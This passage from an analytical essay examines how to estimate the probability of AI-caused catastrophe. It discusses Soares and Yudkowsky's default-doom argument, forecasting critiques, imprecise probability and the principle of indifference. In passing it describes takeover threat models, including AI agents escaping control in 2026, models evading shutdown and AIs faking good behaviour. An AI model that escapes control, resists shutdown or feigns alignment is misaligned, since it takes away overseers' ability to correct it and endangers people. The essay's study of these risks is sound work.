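Two of the best-known scientists in the field also connect their concern with how little anyone knows. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, told BBC radio that December that he saw a 10 to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years. He added that people had never had to deal with things more intelligent than themselves. The first International AI Safety Report (2025), which Yoshua Bengio chaired, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that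 act early on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for better evidence, it may be too late. fergusq correctly took the passage as an admission that strong evidence was missing, but Bengio's point is about when to act, and it holds for a wide range of probabilities. Hinton's figure is well above Chappell's, and the lack of precedent alone cannot explain why it should be 10% rather than 1%.

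### Disaster as the default

In 2022 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), put the chance of ruin from AI within our lifetimes above 90%, so he does not think he is worrying about a small chance of an enormous loss. He had noticed that people took him to be predicting a narrow, peculiar chain of events, and replied that survival was the narrow outcome because it required so many things to go right.

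A leading developer has to know of and accept a way to use an early AI to protect the world from more dangerous ones. The developer needs time to make its system safe, so it needs either a lead of several years or rivals who hold back. Researchers have to spot and solve every lethal problem in advance, largely without a real superhuman system to study. Managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and everyone has to keep the technology secret.

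Multiplying the chances of such conditions can mislead if the conditions are not independent. Ten independent conditions with an 80% chance each leave an 11% chance of survival. If all ten depend on a single fact, such as whether governments and developers are competent, the chance could be as high as 80%. Soares accepted that adding conditions could not push the chance of survival below the chance that he was wrong about human competence, but he thought that chance small, citing the American government's handling of Covid tests and masks. He also thought it wishful to hope that an alarming accident with AI would make people act sensibly. The developers' pauses in 2026, after AI agents escaped, are some evidence against his view.

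One reader noticed that Soares had left out the premise that an early AI which escaped control would defeat humanity. An AI can disobey its makers without killing everyone. A defender replied that human intelligence would not be hard to surpass, because evolution never selected people for doing science. The defender cited the board game Go, where a professional last beat the best AI only about a year after an AI first beat a professional. The defender called this a strong hint rather than a proof. That seems right, because an AI trying to defeat humanity could not practise the way a Go program can, by playing millions of games against itself.

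Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, made the case for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, they think it is easy to predict that, by default, people will lose control of superhuman AI, with consequences severe enough to threaten human survival. In *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Quirk calls their distinction between hard and easy predictions one of the book's strong passages. For example, nobody can predict tomorrow's winning lottery numbers, but anyone can predict that a person who buys one ticket won't win. The book includes a story of how an AI might take over, which they stress in its online supplement, *Resources for Part II*, isn't a prediction. They write that any particular path becomes very unlikely after only a few plausible choices, but that many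 paths lead to the same outcome. They can therefore agree with Cowen that every specific scenario is improbable and still expect people to lose control of superhuman AI by default.

They think the call is easy because of how developers produce modern AI. Engineers decide what each part of ordinary software does, but the developers of a large AI model set up a process that repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers until the model's answers score well. Nobody writes the model's goals or can reliably read them off the numbers. The book's supplement on this subject, *Resources for Chapter 2*, has the heading "Grown, Not Crafted". Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that building superhuman AI soon would be "a death sentence" if people did it with anything like modern methods and the present level of understanding.

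Supporters also set the argument out in steps. A capable AI that understands its situation, and does not value human survival for its own sake, will want to kill people if it can, because of instrumental convergence. AIs will not value human survival for its own sake without a breakthrough. Developers will make early systems powerful enough to kill people unless countries and companies coordinate. If neither the breakthrough nor the coordination is likely to come in time, disaster is likely.

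Ignorance supports only part of this argument. Yudkowsky and Soares agree with most of the field that nobody yet knows how to steer a superhuman AI, but that leads to disaster only if an unsteered AI would do something catastrophic. To argue that it would, they rely on claims to know what training does to a system's goals, how a powerful system would behave, and how companies and governments will act. Someone ignorant about all three would have no reason to expect disaster, just as Cowen has no reason to expect safety.

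Critics have therefore attacked the book's claims to knowledge. A review in Lawfare says the book does not settle how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong ones would actually defeat humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say they expected evidence and found vague theory illustrated with parables and analogies. They have an interest in the dispute, since critics of their work say it will destroy the world, but their complaint is partly fair. The lottery example shows that an outcome can be easier to foresee than the path to it, but not that this is true of AI. We can predict that a ticket will lose because the odds are known and millions of people have lost before, whereas superhuman AI has neither known odds nor a record.

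This position differs from Chappell's in more than tone. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Alexander observes that MIRI and its more moderate allies honestly believe what they say, although each side also thinks its own message is better public relations.

### What follows if each argument succeeds

If Alexander is right, radical uncertainty about AI gives Cowen's readers no reason for either calm or alarm. Anyone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million, or at 90%, needs other grounds for that estimate.

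If Chappell's argument works, people should spend something on research and precautions whether they put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% or 5%. This makes the argument useful as a guide to action, but it also means that the argument gives someone whose estimate is 0.1% no reason to raise it to 5%.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, if sound, would establish much more than Alexander's, but its conclusion applies only if someone builds superhuman AI by present methods. A reader who accepted all their premises but saw only a 20% chance of that happening this century would put the risk from such AI at about 20%. The argument would also refute Cowen more thoroughly than Alexander tries to. Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that nobody can foresee how AI will go, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think we can already foresee the most important part.

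## The case for giving no single probability

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base policy on any of these estimates, whether Alexander's 33%, Soares's 90% or Chappell's much lower figure. They write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, everyone would ask for the evidence, and that a probability about AI deserves the same treatment. They don't object to forecasting as research, or to companies using forecasts privately. But they argue that a government owes people reasons when it limits their freedom, for example by restricting the release of open AI models, and that a probability the forecaster can't justify doesn't provide any.

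They think a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by appealing to past frequencies, to a theory or to personal judgement. They find all three inadequate for human extinction through AI.

### Frequencies, theories and judgement

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Choosing a different set of past drivers might change the estimate by 20%, a difference an insurer can accept. Comparable cases are harder to find for political events. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who made superforecasters famous, noted that when Greece seemed about to leave the euro in 2015, no country had ever done so. He added that a forecaster could still treat the case as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. People estimating the risk from AI have compared it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents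 with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. They accept that AI differs from Tetlock's cases only in degree.

A good theory can make up for missing cases. Nobody has seen a huge asteroid strike the Earth, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help physicists work out how big an impact would darken the skies and ruin world agriculture. The closest equivalent for AI is estimates of the computing power human-level AI would need, based on the assumption that it would need about as much as a brain. Even if that assumption is right, the estimates don't show whether people would stay in control.

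Extrapolation can also fail where data are plentiful. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses a catalogue of over 13,000 terrorist attacks across fifty years, whose death tolls follow a regular curve. Extending the curve to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists cause extinction in the next fifty years. But the data only cover attacks with up to a few thousand deaths, about seven orders of magnitude short of extinction. A slight bend in the curve could make the true figure a thousand times lower, and for AI there is no such curve to extend.

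The remaining basis for a probability is judgement. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differed by a factor of more than a hundred. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons forecasters gave, one of which was that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. They see nothing wrong with such speculation, but they don't think forecasters have special knowledge that makes their hunches better than anyone else's.

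A precise-looking probability can come largely from how the question is asked. In surveys cited by titotal, the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100. When they answered in percentages, the median was 2%. In a follow-up, the institute gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked them to fill in "1 in X". The median was then 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. Most of these people had probably never thought about the question, so the result may exaggerate how easily a specialist's estimate would move.

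Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published numbers are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. These suspicions are reasonable, but they don't show how large the error is. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave aside possible biases in the other direction because of their view about the burden of proof, which a later section discusses.

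### How much a track record can show

A forecaster who can't explain an estimate might still point to past successes, which are usually measured with a scoring rule. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Suppose one person gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it a one-in-a-million chance, and it doesn't happen. The second person scores better, but only by 0.0001 on the Brier score and 0.01 on the logarithmic score. A little luck on other questions would easily outweigh that difference.

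Narayanan and Kapoor turn this into a thought experiment. Forecasters F and G answer different sets of questions, and in each set the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that G says 1% whenever the true probability is lower than that. F is the better forecaster, and Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts it would take for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G.

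G's floor affects only one question in a hundred. On those questions F's average advantage is of the order of 0.01 under the logarithmic score and 0.01² under the Brier score. Across all questions it is therefore of the order of 0.01² and 0.01³. Luck gives individual scores a variance of about 0.1, so the average of N scores has a typical error of √(0.1/N). For that error to be smaller than F's advantage, N has to be around

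1/0.01⁴ = 100 million (logarithmic score)

1/0.01⁶ = 1 trillion (Brier score).

Their conclusion that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically overrates rare events is too strong, because much of the luck comes from giving F and G different questions. If both answered the same questions, they would get identical scores on 99% of them. On the same assumptions, about 100,000 forecasts would then be enough under either rule, and a tester who asked only about events with a true chance below 1% would need about 1,000. A tester could find that many questions about rare floods, bank failures and engine faults, but not about events that resemble human extinction, and someone good at judging floods may be hopeless at judging AI. The conclusion therefore holds for AI extinction, but mainly because there are no comparable cases.

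The tournament's reciprocal scoring, in which people predicted one another's answers, doesn't solve this problem. It works if careful thought brings everyone closer to the truth. But when there is little evidence, people can score well by staying near the last published median, and the estimates may then converge without becoming more accurate.

### Hickman's defence of numbers

Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied that people who avoid probabilities still make forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, favour policies that help "even if the risk is negligible" and say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, but Hickman asks by how much. Words like "negligible" are a poor substitute for a number because readers interpret them so differently. An intelligence analyst found this when he asked 23 NATO officers what such phrases meant.

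She imagines two people, one who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and one who puts it at 10%. Both would worry more if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The first gives such an attack a 1% chance and would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. The second gives it an 80% chance and would raise the estimate only to 10.2%. Readers can tell what each person expects from these numbers, but couldn't from words like "unlikely" and "quite likely".

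The first person's numbers are inconsistent. By the averaging rule in the first section, a 1% chance of raising her credence to one in a thousand requires a present credence of at least one in a hundred thousand, ten times her starting figure. This error rather helps Hickman's case, because nobody could have found it if she had said only that she was not very worried.

Numbers also let people track how a forecast changes and hold forecasters to account. In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The community's estimate was 34% in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% by 11 February, two weeks before the invasion. In the same period prominent outlets published articles saying that Russia probably would not attack, and readers could see afterwards who had done better.

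The example shows why numbers are useful, but it is an easy case because wars have many precedents and the answer came within weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects when the questions are clear. So both sides could agree to trust people who have correctly predicted the pace of AI to predict it again. They still disagree about what that record shows about danger, because someone could correctly predict the year each new ability arrives without knowing anything about whether people can control the result.

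Hickman says that the exact spread of estimates matters less to a government than identifying the events that would come before a catastrophe and deciding how much risk to accept. Governments also have to divide money between asteroids, climate change and AI, which requires some view of how the dangers compare. The need to compare them is a good argument for stating beliefs in numbers, but it doesn't make the beliefs well founded or require each one to be a single number.

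### Ranges in place of one number

Someone who wants to be clear but thinks 3% is falsely precise can give a range. Imprecise probability represents a person's belief in a claim with a set of credences instead of a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares this set to a committee in the person's head. Each member has an exact credence in every claim and updates it using Bayes' theorem. The committee includes every opinion the evidence allows, and the person firmly believes only what all the members accept.

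In the earlier example of Chappell's method, a person took a weighted average of 0.01%, 1% and 10% to get a single estimate of 0.66%. A defender of ranges would say that she has no good basis for her weights, so she should report only the range "0.01% to 10%".

A well-known puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg supports ranges. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue. Many of the same people would rather bet that a marble is *not* red than that it is *not* blue. No single set of probabilities fits both choices, since the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the opposite. A range explains them easily. The chance of red is exactly one third, the chance of blue is anywhere from 0 to two thirds, and people prefer bets with known odds. (Some economists think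 people just suspect that a stranger offering a bet has rigged it.)

Supporters of giving a single probability can reply that firmness, as with the two coins in the first section, already captures how thin the evidence is. That is true, but firmness doesn't explain why a person might reasonably prefer to bet on the well-tested coin today.

#### A range that never narrows

A person who takes radical uncertainty about AI literally might make her range as wide as possible, from 0 to 100%. The trouble is that she could then never learn anything. Suppose that some new evidence is nine times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it is not. For each committee member, Bayes' theorem gives

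new credence = 9p / (9p + 1 − p),

where p is the old credence. A member at 50% moves to 90%, and a member at 1% moves to about 8%. But there are members at every value between 0 and 100%, including some so close to 0 that they end up at 1%, or at 0.001%. Every member moves except those at exactly 0 or 100%, and the range as a whole is still 0 to 100%. Philosophers call this belief inertia. An agnostic of this kind would keep the same range after an AI had seized a power station.

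The statistician Peter Walley accepted the result. He thought complete ignorance was a trivial state and that nobody should expect much of it. Evidence can shift slightly narrower ranges. If the committee's opinions run from 1% to 50%, the same evidence moves them to between 8% and 90%. Others would exclude members whose opinions made the evidence look very improbable. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the difficulty may be general. In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Vallinder examines it for people who include every set of credences compatible with their evidence, the rule that makes using ranges seem honest.

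The agnostic about AI therefore has to exclude some estimates. If her range starts at 0.01% instead of 0, somebody can ask why it doesn't start at 0.001%, and she will have no better answer than Chappell has for his own figures. A range is less misleading than a single figure, but its endpoints are still arbitrary.

#### Elga's two bets

A range also has to help a person choose. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, thinks a perfectly rational person would have an exact probability even where he sees the appeal of a range. In his example, a stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then another tube of toothpaste. Nobody has a theory of what such people carry, and any exact probability of more toothpaste seems absurd.

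He asks us to imagine someone whose credence in rain tomorrow is the range from 10% to 80%. She cares only about money, and she knows that she will get two offers, one straight after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Taking both bets guarantees a profit of $5. Anyone with a single probability takes at least one of them, because A is favourable if that probability is below 60% and B is favourable if it is above 40%. But across the woman's range, A's average payoff runs from a loss of $5 to a gain of $12.50, and B's from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10. If such a range makes each bet optional, she may refuse both and miss a guaranteed $5 profit.

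Elga considers several ways for the bettor to avoid refusing both bets. She could bet as if her credence were the middle of the range, 45%, but that brings back the false precision. Refusing A could narrow her range and commit her to taking B. But by the same reasoning, choosing to wear a raincoat would make her more confident of rain, even though her choice of coat is no evidence about the weather. Or she could resolve to take B if she refuses A. Elga objects that she cares only about money, and when she is offered B, its payoffs are the same whether or not she took A.

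In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga later accepted that his argument does not defeat one rule, which is to pick the option whose lowest average payoff across a person's range of probabilities is highest. If someone who follows this rule looks ahead, she sees that taking A will lead her to take B as well, for a sure $5, while refusing A will lead her to refuse B and get nothing. So she takes both. Oddly, the same rule sometimes requires a person to pay to avoid relevant information.

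Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga assumes too much about rationality and that people who use ranges of probabilities can make a reasonable series of choices. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also argues that Elga does not establish his conclusion. Elga has shown that a range gives no advice until somebody adds a rule for choosing, though he has not shown that ranges are irrational.

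The choice of decision rule matters a great deal for AI. Suppose a law would remove the risk of catastrophe, but its costs are as bad as a 1% chance of one. For someone whose range is 0.01% to 10%, the law is worth passing at the top of the range but not at the bottom. If she acts only when every probability in the range supports the same choice, she has no answer. If she decides by the worst case, she passes the law, just as someone with a firm credence of 10% would. Refusing to give a single number can therefore lead to very cautious policy, which is not what Narayanan and Kapoor intended.

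Elga's conclusion is also compatible with much of Narayanan and Kapoor's. He thinks a rational person has an exact credence, but he doesn't claim that everyone with the same evidence must have the same one. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that nobody can justify a particular number to people who doubt it. A minister could meet Elga's standard by having an exact credence of 2% and still have no right to expect the public to share it.

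### Lohn's three numbers

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, the CSET brief on the half-seen die, Lohn (2026) still asks experts for numbers, but for more than one. Lohn calls the two answers in the first section belief and plausibility. Belief is the strength of the evidence for an outcome, which is 1/6 for a star. Plausibility is what remains after removing the evidence against the outcome, which leaves 4/6 for a star. Probability can be a third number. Someone who has seen three faces, one with a star and two blank, might answer 1/3 because a third of the faces she has seen have stars.

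Belief and plausibility come from a mathematical theory of evidence that Glenn Shafer published in 1976. Lohn also illustrates them with a trial. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard, the jury has 80% belief that Mustard is guilty. The other 20% is not belief that he is innocent, because an unreliable witness may still be right.

Lohn writes an expert's view of AI as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). The die gives [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. To turn the three into a probability he uses

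probability = C / (C + N),

which gives 1/3 for the die.

Lohn applies this to the sceptics and the concerned participants in the 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues, whose estimates he gives as 0.1% and 25%. The sceptics' view might be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5], and 0.0005 divided by 0.5 is 0.1%. The concerned view might be [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], and 0.0005 divided by 0.002 is 25%. Both groups would have the same 0.05% belief in catastrophe, and would differ only in how strongly they believe it won't happen and in how much they don't know. Lohn presents this as a mathematical possibility. The reasons participants gave suggest that their beliefs about catastrophe did differ, since the concerned group cited cases of cleverer species wiping out others and the sceptics expected large changes to be slow.

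The conversion to a single probability is the weak point, because it leaves ignorance out. The concerned person's 25% depends entirely on a 1-to-3 ratio within the 0.2% of the question they claim to know anything about. Someone with no ignorance and the view [0.25, 0.75, 0] would get the same 25%. Lohn says in a footnote that ignorance acts like a 50% prior. That makes sense if C and N measure how strongly the evidence favours each side, since even starting odds would become odds of C to N. But then the amount of ignorance has no effect on the result. If ignorance instead means a share of the question that might go either way, a person could just as well split it equally and add half to C. The concerned person's view would then give about 50% and the other view about 25%, so a 250-fold disagreement would become a twofold one.

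| Treatment of ignorance | Sceptical view | Concerned view |
|---|---|---|
| Count none of it towards catastrophe (belief) | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Leave it out (Lohn's conversion) | 0.1% | 25% |
| Split it equally | 25% | 50% |
| Count all of it towards catastrophe (plausibility) | 50% | 99.9% |

The evidence is the same in every row, so the probabilities differ only because of the rule used to convert that evidence into a number. Dividing the uncertainty equally among the possible outcomes is open to dispute, as the next section explains, but omitting this step also needs a defence.

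Combining experts' estimates causes similar trouble. Lohn imagines two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined belief rises to 32%, because both have some evidence for catastrophe and none against it. If the remainder is instead certainty that all will be well, one standard rule gives a combined belief of 4.2%. Another rule treats the disagreement in this second case as further ignorance, and gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. Lohn admits that this variation is an important shortcoming, and that belief and plausibility are also attempts to quantify something nobody can know. He aims to describe risk better rather than measure it more accurately.

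By that standard, Lohn's practical advice is good. He wants officials to keep asking experts for a probability, and also to ask how strong the evidence is for and against catastrophe. The answers would show whether someone who says 25% has a detailed case or hardly any information. Officials should be careful with plausibility, though. Lohn thinks alarmingly high figures might lead to more aggressive policy, but plausibility can be high without any evidence for catastrophe. The claim that the unexplained smudge in the astronomers' photograph was an invading fleet would also have a plausibility near 100%, because nobody had any evidence against it.

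### Whether evidence could ever settle the number

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay from February 2026, denies that enough evidence would eventually bring reasonable people to one estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. In the essay, a probability is canonical if it stays about the same whichever reasonable scientific framework a person starts from. The chance of a large asteroid impact is canonical, because observations of orbits push everyone towards the same figure. The essay argues that the chance of an AI catastrophe is not canonical, even for an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power.

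The argument uses Bayes' theorem in the form

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how much better one theory predicted the evidence than its rival did. If a theory of doom and a theory of safety both predict everything that has happened so far, the ratio is 1 and the old odds remain. Those old odds depend on which theory seems simpler, and that depends on the concepts a person starts with. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. Yudkowsky mocked this with a parable about an approaching asteroid that people expect to make them immortal. Disaster is the simple prediction for someone who thinks in Yudkowsky's terms and a contrived one for someone who thinks in Bostrom's.

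Averaging over many theories, as Chappell does, may not help, because the result depends on how much weight each theory gets. Suppose that one family of theories puts the risk at 80% and another puts it at 1% (invented figures). Someone whose framework gives the first family 95% of the weight gets an average of about 76%, while someone whose framework gives it 5% gets about 5%.

New events can even push two people's estimates further apart. If an AI finds many security flaws in software, one person might raise her estimate because she thinks AI's abilities are growing faster than our ability to control it, while another might lower his because he expects the warning to make governments act. People can interpret the escapes of AI agents in 2026, and the pauses that followed, in either way.

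The author also raises a problem of definition. Many people define existential catastrophe as a *permanent* loss of humanity's potential, but no test covering a limited stretch of the future can establish that recovery will never come. Two people may therefore be estimating slightly different events. This matters for lasting collapse or loss of control, but much less for extinction, which is fairly easy to recognise.

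A critic replied that ordinary evidence does bear on the question. If no meteor had ever hit a planet and its inhabitants saw one the size of the Moon approaching, they could use physics to work out what would happen. Similarly, people can learn a great deal about AI from what they know of algorithms, economics and politics. Both sides already argue from such knowledge, and each can test the other's assumptions. The essay's author answered that everyone agrees about the mechanism in the meteor case but not in the AI case, and that more facts would not help if both sides' theories predict them equally well.

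The critic has the stronger argument. Two theories predict the same facts equally well only if somebody has built them to, and the actual theories about AI often don't. They differ on observable questions, such as whether training gives systems goals that nobody intended, whether those systems resist correction, and how quickly governments respond. A thousand years of safe AI would also change the original odds, contrary to the author's claim. It would count against a theory that predicts a 1% chance of catastrophe each year by a factor of more than 20,000. The author's claim holds only for theories in which AI causes no trouble until it passes some threshold it has not yet reached. Yudkowsky and Soares's view is partly of this kind, so the problem is real for one important position, but it doesn't apply to unprecedented events in general.

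The essay's remedy, which is useful even if its proof is overstated, is for rival groups to agree in advance on an event that would come before a catastrophe, such as an AI illicitly acquiring $100 million worth of computing resources, and on which way it would move their estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues came close to this with their question about models that could evade shutdown. The sceptics and the concerned agreed that such a finding would be bad news, but their median estimates would still have differed at least 25-fold.

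## Whether ignorance means treating outcomes as equally likely

One row of the table above splits probability equally between the possible outcomes. This follows the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probabilities when the evidence doesn't favour any of them. For example, someone with no reason to favour any face of a six-sided die gives each a probability of one sixth. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace built his theory of probability on this idea. In his *Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), he told readers to reduce a question to cases about which they are equally undecided, then count the favourable ones.

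Laplace also applied the rule to unknown chances. The formula for the untested coin in the first section is his, and it treats every possible bias as equally likely. He used it to calculate the odds that the sun would rise the next day. Taking recorded history to be 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, he got odds of 1,826,214 to 1. But he added that the odds were far higher for anyone who understood what makes the sun rise.

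John Maynard Keynes gave the principle of indifference its name in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) and explained how it goes wrong. Suppose someone knows nothing about the colour of a book. It is either red or not red, so the principle gives red a probability of one half. By the same reasoning, black and blue each get one half, and the three probabilities add up to 150%. Keynes thought people should apply the principle only to alternatives that they can't divide into further alternatives of the same kind. The faces of a die pass this test, but "not red" fails because it divides into black, blue and so on, and "AI goes well" and "AI goes badly" fail for the same reason.

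### How the partition decides the answer

Scott Alexander uses the coarsest partition, yes or no. On Astral Codex Ten he asks "are bloxors greeblic?", using made-up words, and says that someone who is totally uncertain should answer 50%. Any other number would favour yes or no without a reason. But the rule can't hold for every statement. If "bloxors are greeblic", "bloxors are slithy" and "bloxors are both" each get 50%, then there is no chance that bloxors are one without the other, and someone who knows nothing about bloxors has no reason to rule that out.

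Alexander uses the rule to argue that anyone who gives a figure other than 50% must be relying on something besides uncertainty. That is true, but anyone who gives 50% is also relying on something else, the choice to ask a question with two answers. Alexander does not claim that AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone, but a participant in one online discussion did apply the rule to AI. This person argued that outcomes become unpredictable once transformative AI arrives, so nobody should favour survival as a hypothesis and its chance is 50%.

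Dividing the possibilities more finely gives a much lower figure. Alexander suggests that when Cowen calls every scenario distant, he may be reasoning that extinction is one of perhaps a hundred possible futures and so has a 1% chance. In Alexander's example of an alien starship, if killing everyone is one of a hundred things the aliens might do, the danger is 1%, and someone who thought of enough other possibilities could get it below 0.5%. He objects that the scenarios are neither equally specific nor equally likely, so aliens whose religion requires them to give gingerbread cookies to one civilisation every 555 galactic years should not count for as much as aliens who want to study us.

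A pessimist could also lengthen the list by separating death by alien weapons from death by alien disease. The chance of extinction is the sum of the chances of all the scenarios that end in it. Suppose there are 1,000 scenarios, each with a 0.1% chance. If one is fatal, the chance of extinction is 0.1%, and if 400 are, it is 40%. Every scenario is unlikely in both cases, so Cowen's premise doesn't limit the total chance of extinction.

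Another participant in the online discussion parodied the 50% claim by treating the number of people alive after the arrival of transformative AI as equally likely to be anything from zero to the population of an intergalactic civilisation. The chance of extinction is then almost zero, and even with a maximum of eight billion people it is only about one in eight billion. A second version of the parody gives each person a 50% chance of survival, so roughly half of humanity lives and extinction is again practically impossible. This version treats deaths as independent, like separate coin tosses. Anything able to kill four billion people might well be able to kill the rest, but that objection relies on knowledge of how disasters work.

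At the other extreme, an unfinished draft called *AGI: The Depth of Our Uncertainty* set out to show that ignorance about AGI implies near-certain doom. One way to get that result is to treat every arrangement of the Earth's atoms as an equally likely outcome of powerful AI. Almost none of those arrangements include living people, so everyone would almost certainly die. But by the same reasoning, the steam engine would almost certainly have killed everyone, since it also rearranged matter in ways nobody foresaw. To separate AI from the steam engine, a pessimist needs evidence that AI would rearrange far more matter and that its goals would not require keeping people alive.

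### The cube factory

Spreading credence evenly over a measurable quantity instead of a list doesn't avoid these troubles, as the philosopher Bas van Fraassen showed in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). A factory makes cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. How likely is it that the next cube has an edge of 1 cm or less? If every edge length is equally likely, the answer is 1/2. But an edge of 1 cm or less means a face area of at most 1 cm², out of a possible 4 cm², so if every area is equally likely, the answer is 1/4. It also means a volume of at most 1 cm³, out of a possible 8 cm³, so if every volume is equally likely, the answer is 1/8.

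The same thing happens with AI. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is the same every year. If r is the yearly risk, then

risk over a century = 1 − (1 − r)¹⁰⁰,

which exceeds one half once r is above about 0.69%. A person who knows nothing about r except that it is between 0 and 10% might treat every value in that range as equally likely. Since about 93% of the range is above 0.69%, she is 93% sure that the century's risk exceeds one half. Someone else, equally ignorant, treats every value of the century's risk as equally likely, and is only 50% sure.

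| What the person spreads evenly | Chance that the century's risk exceeds one half | Overall chance of catastrophe this century | Chance that the yearly risk exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk, from 0 to 10% | 93% | 90% | 50% |
| Yearly risk, from 0 to 1% | 31% | 37% | 0% |
| The century's risk, from 0 to 100% | 50% | 50% | 0.6% |

Nobody in the table has any evidence about AI. The person whose estimate for the century seems moderate is almost certain that the yearly risk is below 5%. Lowering the top of the yearly range from 10% to 1% cuts the chance of catastrophe over the century from 90% to 37%.

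Spreading credence over orders of magnitude looks more modest because it leaves plenty of room for a tiny probability, but the average can still be far higher than the median. In the "humble cosmologist" thought experiment, a journalist asks a cosmologist how likely it is that our universe is a computer simulation whose makers will switch it off. The cosmologist has no idea. When the journalist insists on numbers, he gives a 1% chance that the true probability is between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 10⁻⁹⁹, another 1% that it is between 10⁻⁹⁹ and 10⁻⁹⁸, and so on up to a 1% chance that it is between 10% and 100%. His median is one in 10⁵⁰, but the average is 1 in 230, which the journalist reports as a renowned cosmologist's estimate of the chance of shutdown.

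The cosmologist is horrified, but the journalist's arithmetic is correct. About 90% of the average comes from the slice between 10% and 100%. If the cosmologist really believed in his spread, he should be willing to press a button that would remove the threat for ever but carried a 1-in-1,000 risk of destroying the universe. Most people would think him mad to press it. He meant his numbers to express "I don't know", but the average also depends largely on his arbitrary lower limit. If he had used ten slices, down to one in ten billion, and given each a 10% chance, the average would have been 4.3%. With a thousand equally likely slices, it would have been 0.04%.

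### Attempts to repair the principle

*On Having No Clue*, an online essay, illustrates the difficulty with two possible outcomes, A and B. Someone who has no clue which will happen gives each a probability of 50%. Then she notices that A could happen in two ways, A1 and A2, and has no clue which of A1, A2 and B is most likely. She now gives each a third, so the probability of A rises to two thirds. She can insist on dividing the possibilities into A and B, but that division is right only if A and B are equally likely, which is what she was trying to establish.

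One reader of the essay proposed giving more weight to simpler hypotheses. A1 is usually A with some extra detail, so splitting A should not increase its share. In the standard version of this idea, every additional binary digit that a hypothesis takes to describe halves its weight:

weight ∝ 2^(−length of description).

This rule gives the gingerbread aliens very little weight, which answers Alexander's complaint about specificity. But the length of a description depends on the language it's written in. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AIs might fake good behaviour, notes that writers often dismiss this problem because changing the language adds only a constant to every length. He isn't sure when such constants matter. They could matter a lot here, since ten extra binary digits reduce a hypothesis's weight about a thousandfold. The two sides also disagree about which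 AI outcome is the simple one, as the comparison of Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's concepts showed. So simplicity can rule out some silly partitions, but we can't use it to choose among the serious ones.

Another reader thought we can find the natural way to divide outcomes if we know the process that produces them. For example, a screen might show a coin landing in one of three ways: tails, heads and then tails, or heads twice. If the screen is playing one of three recorded clips, it is reasonable to give each a probability of one third. If somebody is tossing a coin, and tosses it a second time only if the first toss lands heads, then tails on the first toss has a probability of one half and the other two sequences have a probability of one quarter each.

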